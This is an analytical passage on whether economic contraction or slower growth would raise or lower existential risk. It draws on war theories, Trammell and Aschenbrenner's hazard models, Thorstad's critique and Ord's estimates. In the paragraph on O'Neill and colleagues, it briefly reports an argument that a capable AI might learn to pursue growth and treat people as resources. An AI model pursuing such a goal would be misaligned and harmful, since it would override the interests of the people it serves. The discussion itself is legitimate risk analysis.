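The danger would be much greater if economic decline made states more willing to fight. Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory, set out most fully in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), is that trade keeps states peaceful only as long as they expect it to continue. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them may decide to seize what it needs. Copeland's examples include Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo. Critics reply that Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and that the embargo was a response to Japan's expansion.

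Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a degraded supply chain is more dangerous than an investment bust. In a bust, any country with money can buy chips cheaply. If chips became scarce and the few suppliers served only their allies, a state without access would have a stronger reason to use force or threats.

Copeland argued in an earlier book, *The Origins of Major War* (2000), that a dominant state is most likely to start a major war when it is still strong but expects a deep decline. Michael Beckley (2023) makes a similar case about rising powers whose growth slows sharply. He found that over the past 150 years such countries tended to become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad, and he sees the same danger in China. Japan fits this view poorly, since it stayed peaceful after its long boom ended around 1990, though it was also a democracy under American protection.

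Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) found that declining powers are usually more careful. They studied 18 cases since 1870 in which one great power overtook another, and judged that the overtaken power retrenched in 11 to 15 of them, for example by cutting military spending or commitments abroad. Daniel Drezner's *The System Worked* (2014) found no rise in wars between states after the 2008 financial crisis. The Great Depression is the obvious counterexample, although it led to a world war only after almost a decade, and through extremist governments in Germany and Japan.

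An ordinary recession or investment bust seems unlikely to cause a war between the United States and China by itself. A lasting shortage that hurt one of them much more than the other would be more worrying. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the two countries could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any data centre that seemed close to a dangerous breakthrough. If nobody could replace broken chips, that threat would be more frightening, but a state falling behind would also gain more by carrying it out.

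## Whether contraction raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

A contraction could delay dangerous new technologies, but it would also leave people with less money to protect themselves from existing ones. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which presents the best-known economic model of this trade-off for existential risk, concludes that once dangerous technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

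### How small yearly risks add up

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving from now until year T is

exp(−∫δ dt),

where the integral adds up the hazard rates of all the years until T. Economists call this sum cumulative risk. At a constant 0.1% a year, cumulative risk over 1,000 years is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the chance of surviving is e⁻¹, or 37%. Many models use 0.1% because Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics did, but nobody has measured the true figure.

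If technology stands still for a while and then progresses as it would have otherwise, the standstill adds years at the current hazard rate. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe during those years.

| Length of standstill | Hazard of 0.1% a year | Hazard of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 5% |
| 100 years | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 99% |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant, however small it is, a catastrophe is eventually certain. Humanity can survive in the long run only if that risk falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all years stays finite. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a single decade of economic contraction, unless that decade itself raises the risk, for example by bringing nuclear powers closer to war.

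The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), comparing humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if the climb stops halfway. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had no good alternative to fossil fuels and would have had to choose between poverty and severe climate change. MacAskill adds that a standstill could last a very long time. Even if it had a 90% chance of ending within 200 years, a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years would make its average length more than 1,000 years.

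MacAskill worried mainly that a shrinking population would have too few researchers to keep finding new ideas. AI systems now do a growing share of research, so stagnation for this reason looks less likely than it did in 2022. A lasting shortage of energy or chips could still cause stagnation.

### Why growth might reduce the total

Economists distinguish state risk, the danger of possessing a technology, from transition risk, the danger of developing it. A nuclear arsenal poses state risk because it is dangerous every year it exists. An experiment with a new virus poses transition risk because it is dangerous mainly while scientists carry it out.

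Faster growth reduces state risk by shortening the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage carries a hazard of 0.2% a year, a world that passes through it in 50 years has a 90% chance of survival, while one that moves at half the speed and takes 100 years has an 82% chance. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, cumulative risk is the integral of the hazard rate δ(A) divided by the speed of technological progress dA/dt, over all levels of technology A, so doubling the speed halves the risk at each level.

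This assumes that safer technology lies ahead. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain however fast the economy grows. Growth can't make the catastrophe more likely in that case, but it can make it happen sooner. A world that stopped growing at a hazard of 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average, while one that grew into a permanent hazard of 1% would last about 100. Somebody who cares mainly about the next few centuries could therefore reasonably prefer to stop growth.

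Wealth is the other reason why growth might help. As people get richer, an extra dollar of spending adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying, so they will pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a standard formula for the value of consumption C:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With their central value of γ = 1.5, doubling people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth only 35% as much to them. The next table starts from an illustration in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, in which people consume $20,000 a year and value a year of life at $80,000, and applies the formula to other levels of consumption.

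| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life | As a multiple of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $54,000 | 3.4 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | 4.0 |
| $40,000 | $259,000 | 6.5 |

If people twice as rich will pay more than three times as much to stay alive, the risk of catastrophe may rise while a society is developing dangerous technologies and fall once it is rich enough to spend heavily on controlling them. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In the model, humanity can survive in the long run only if γ is above 1, and most economic estimates put it there.

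In the 2024 simulation, the hazard is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year standstill would lower it by about the same amount.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation also started from a current hazard of about 0.1% but gave only a 19% chance of survival, because the hazard stayed high for centuries. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but neither is a forecast.

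Slow growth may not be enough either. With the 2024 parameters, if technology improved by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage, the hazard would fall so slowly that a catastrophe would still be certain eventually.

### When the economy shrinks

Recessions don't fit easily into the model, because it uses a single number for both the level of technology and the most that people could consume. A recession lowers output but doesn't erase knowledge of how to build weapons. Its effect on long-term risk depends mostly on whether the economy later returns to its old path. If it does, safer technology is hardly delayed. If 5% of output is lost for good, an economy growing by 2% a year reaches each later level about two and a half years late. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, that delay adds about 0.25 percentage points to cumulative risk.

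Trammell and Aschenbrenner come closest to treating decline in a thought experiment where a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. A real contraction would probably be worse in one respect, because dangerous knowledge would remain. Biologists would still know how to modify viruses, and criminals would still have copies of published AI models.

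Meanwhile, people would pay less for protection. In the table, a 20% fall in consumption cuts the value of a year of life by a third. If safety spending fell by a third as well, Aschenbrenner's original formula gives a rough idea of the effect:

δ is proportional to C^ε ÷ H^β,

where C is the world's total consumption and H is its total spending on safety. The 2019 simulation used ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. With both cuts, the hazard rises by about 3%, since the loss of safety spending slightly outweighs the benefit of lower consumption. If the danger comes from knowledge that stays when consumption falls, there is no such benefit, and the hazard rises by about 13%, from 0.1% to 0.113% a year.

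Over a 30-year contraction, that extra hazard would add 0.4 percentage points to cumulative risk. If the contraction also delayed safer technology by 30 years, the delay would add 3 points. On these assumptions, the delay adds more risk than the lost safety spending, but a war could easily add more than both.

A very deep collapse might eventually eliminate dangerous technologies, since a society that can't make chips can't replace its AI systems. But the safeguards could fail first. For example, guards at a weapons site need wages every month, while the weapons may work for decades with little maintenance.

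### Objections to the model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects to treating consumption as the source of danger. People who think existential risk is high mostly fear advanced AI and engineered diseases. These come from better technology, and people could buy more cars and holidays without bringing either closer. If this is right, contraction looks worse, because lower consumption would not reduce the danger.

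Thorstad was criticising Aschenbrenner's original paper. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on the level of technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. The change addresses the part about consumption, but Thorstad also doubts that money can always buy safety. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it, and some researchers think this makes the system more dangerous than having no defence.

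A more serious problem is that the later model still assumes a single planner who balances safety against consumption for everyone. Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. If a $10 billion programme would bring the world $100 billion in benefits, a country with 5% of the world's people might count only its own $5 billion share and refuse to pay. Greater wealth makes the programme more affordable for that country but doesn't remove its reason to wait for others to pay.

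Competition causes a similar problem. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can lead states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. If so, growth alone won't bring the safety spending that the model predicts. But a contraction could still increase the danger if it made rivals more hostile.

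Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, and give an example in which safety improves over time regardless of the economy. The hazard is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is technology and t is time. If A grows more slowly than 1 + t, cumulative risk stays finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster, a catastrophe is certain. This resembles many alignment researchers' fear that investment speeds up AI far more than it speeds up safety work.

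The exponents are also guesses, because nobody has good data on how much the world spends on existential safety or how much that spending achieves. Both exponents could change as new technologies appear. People could also move their spending towards safer products, which would reduce the danger without consuming less. Aschenbrenner's draft found it "surprisingly possible" that the danger grows too quickly for any amount of safety spending to control. In that case neither growth nor contraction could change the final outcome, though either might change when it happens.

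### Whether growth itself makes AI dangerous

*Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, an essay on an online forum, argues that policies usually considered sensible could make an AI catastrophe more likely. Cheaper housing near San Francisco and easier immigration for skilled workers would bring more talented people to the AI industry. Cheap energy would lower the cost of experiments, and a richer economy would offer AI companies more customers and investors. If these effects shortened the time available for alignment research by more than they sped that research up, anyone who considers AI the greatest danger should oppose these policies.

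The essay calls this conclusion distasteful and lists several replies. Housing policy may have too little effect on AI to matter, and severe stagnation could destabilise governments. More talented people might also help alignment research as much as they help the rest of the industry. The essay considers this last reply weaker for cheap energy, because very large experiments are especially likely to make AI more capable.

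Two participants in the same discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper made related arguments for slower growth. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, thinks a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and gets less effort, so its builders have more need of the extra time that slower growth would give them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, argues that builders of unsafe AI also benefit more from extra computing power and can more easily divide their work among many people. Both arguments depend on alignment research continuing in a slower economy.

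In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the pursuit of growth more directly. As post-growth economists, they want rich countries to aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher output. In their view, companies that compete for profit and speed will not build AI that serves human wellbeing. They also argue that AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth would be trained to pursue it too, and that a very capable system might then treat people as resources.

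The argument about competition is the more convincing of the two. AI companies face strong pressure to release products early, but they don't train their models to maximise national output, and a model could learn a harmful goal in any economy. O'Neill and colleagues think AI would be safer if it aimed to meet several needs adequately instead of maximising one measure. This may be good advice, but engineers would still need a way to make a model follow it reliably.

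The proposals from O'Neill and colleagues include limits on energy and computing, non-profit ownership of the main labs, and a preference for AI tools over systems that act on their own. An unplanned contraction would bring few of these changes. It could leave the same companies competing for fewer customers, and governments would have less money to run the proposed job guarantee and public services. The case for a redesigned economy therefore gives little reason to welcome a recession.

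Resilience's *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026) is closer to welcoming physical limits. It cites the writer Michael Harvey's hope that resource shortages will stop technology companies before they merge people with machines. Shortages could do this if they reached AI companies early. But in 2026, chipmakers and data centres outbid most other users for scarce supplies.

The growth models and the post-growth proposals conflict less than they appear to. In the 2024 model, a society could keep consumption at today's level and put every later gain from technology into safety. The annual hazard would then fall by 2% a year from 0.1%, and humanity's chance of long-term survival would be 95%, compared with 65% in the simulation, where people also want to consume more. This works only if technology keeps improving, so a contraction that stopped technological progress as well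 as consumption growth would not have the same effect.

More money for AI labs doesn't always make them more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster once that AI arrives depends on the size of the market.

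### How much of the risk comes from building AI

Slower progress means more years of exposure to state risk. Its effect on transition risk depends on how technological experiments interact. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys its inventors. If each draw is equally dangerous at any speed, drawing more slowly delays the black ball without making it less likely, and the only way to avoid it is to stop drawing permanently.

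Faster work may also make each experiment more dangerous. Researchers who start the next experiment before they understand the last one can't learn from its mistakes, and the same safety staff have more to check. Economists call the hazard convex when doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger per year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some safeguards can instead make the danger rise more slowly than the pace. Testing sewage for new diseases, for example, can cover many biological experiments at once.

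Suppose a dangerous stage of development takes 20 years at the normal pace, and doubling the pace quadruples the annual risk from development. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe during this stage in two hypothetical worlds. In the first, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5% from development at the normal pace and 0.1% from existing technology. In the second, the figures are reversed.

| Pace of development | Mostly from new technology | Mostly from existing technology |
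|---|---|---|
| Double | 19% | 9% |
| Normal | 11% | 11% |
| Half | 9% | 19% |
| One-tenth | 19% | 63% |

When most of the danger comes from new technology, working at half the normal pace is safer than working at full pace. A near standstill is worse than either, because the smaller danger from existing technology then lasts for 200 years. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the 2025 paper as finding that the safest rate of growth stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". This finding doesn't establish the newsletter's conclusion that slowing down usually increases the danger, because the safest rate could be above zero and still well below the present one.

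Estimates of particular risks suggest how much danger a delay might add. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. His estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage were about one in a thousand each. Together, these come to 0.3% a century, or 0.03% a decade. A ten-year delay would therefore reduce the total risk if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.97%.

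Counting Ord's one-in-thirty chance of an engineered pandemic as an existing danger raises the risk added by a decade's delay to about 0.36%, so the delay would have to bring the risk from AI below 9.64% to reduce the total. If existing dangers add 0.1% a year, as the growth models assume, the delay would have to bring the risk from AI below 9%. Anyone who accepts estimates like Ord's should welcome a delay that gives alignment researchers even modest help. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a thousand should not, because on all but the lowest of these estimates of existing danger, the delay would add more risk than it could remove.

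The high estimates also weaken the common argument that the risk is worth taking because AI will make people richer. If γ is above 1, as it must be for long-term survival in the 2024 model, extra consumption can improve people's lives only up to a limit, however rich they become. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, summarises work by the economist Charles Jones, who finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about developing AI for economic gain alone. He makes an exception if AI could greatly lengthen people's lives, because it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

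A contraction would make people poorer even if it delayed AI, and some kinds may not delay it. An AI investment bust that didn't spread to the wider economy would slow the labs while leaving most people about as rich as before. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, it would probably lower the total risk, provided alignment research kept its funding. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would slow AI for longer, but a war that destroyed them could raise the risk by much more than the delay lowered it. Energy scarcity could well be the worst for safety, because it would make most people poorer and governments weaker while AI companies could still afford electricity.
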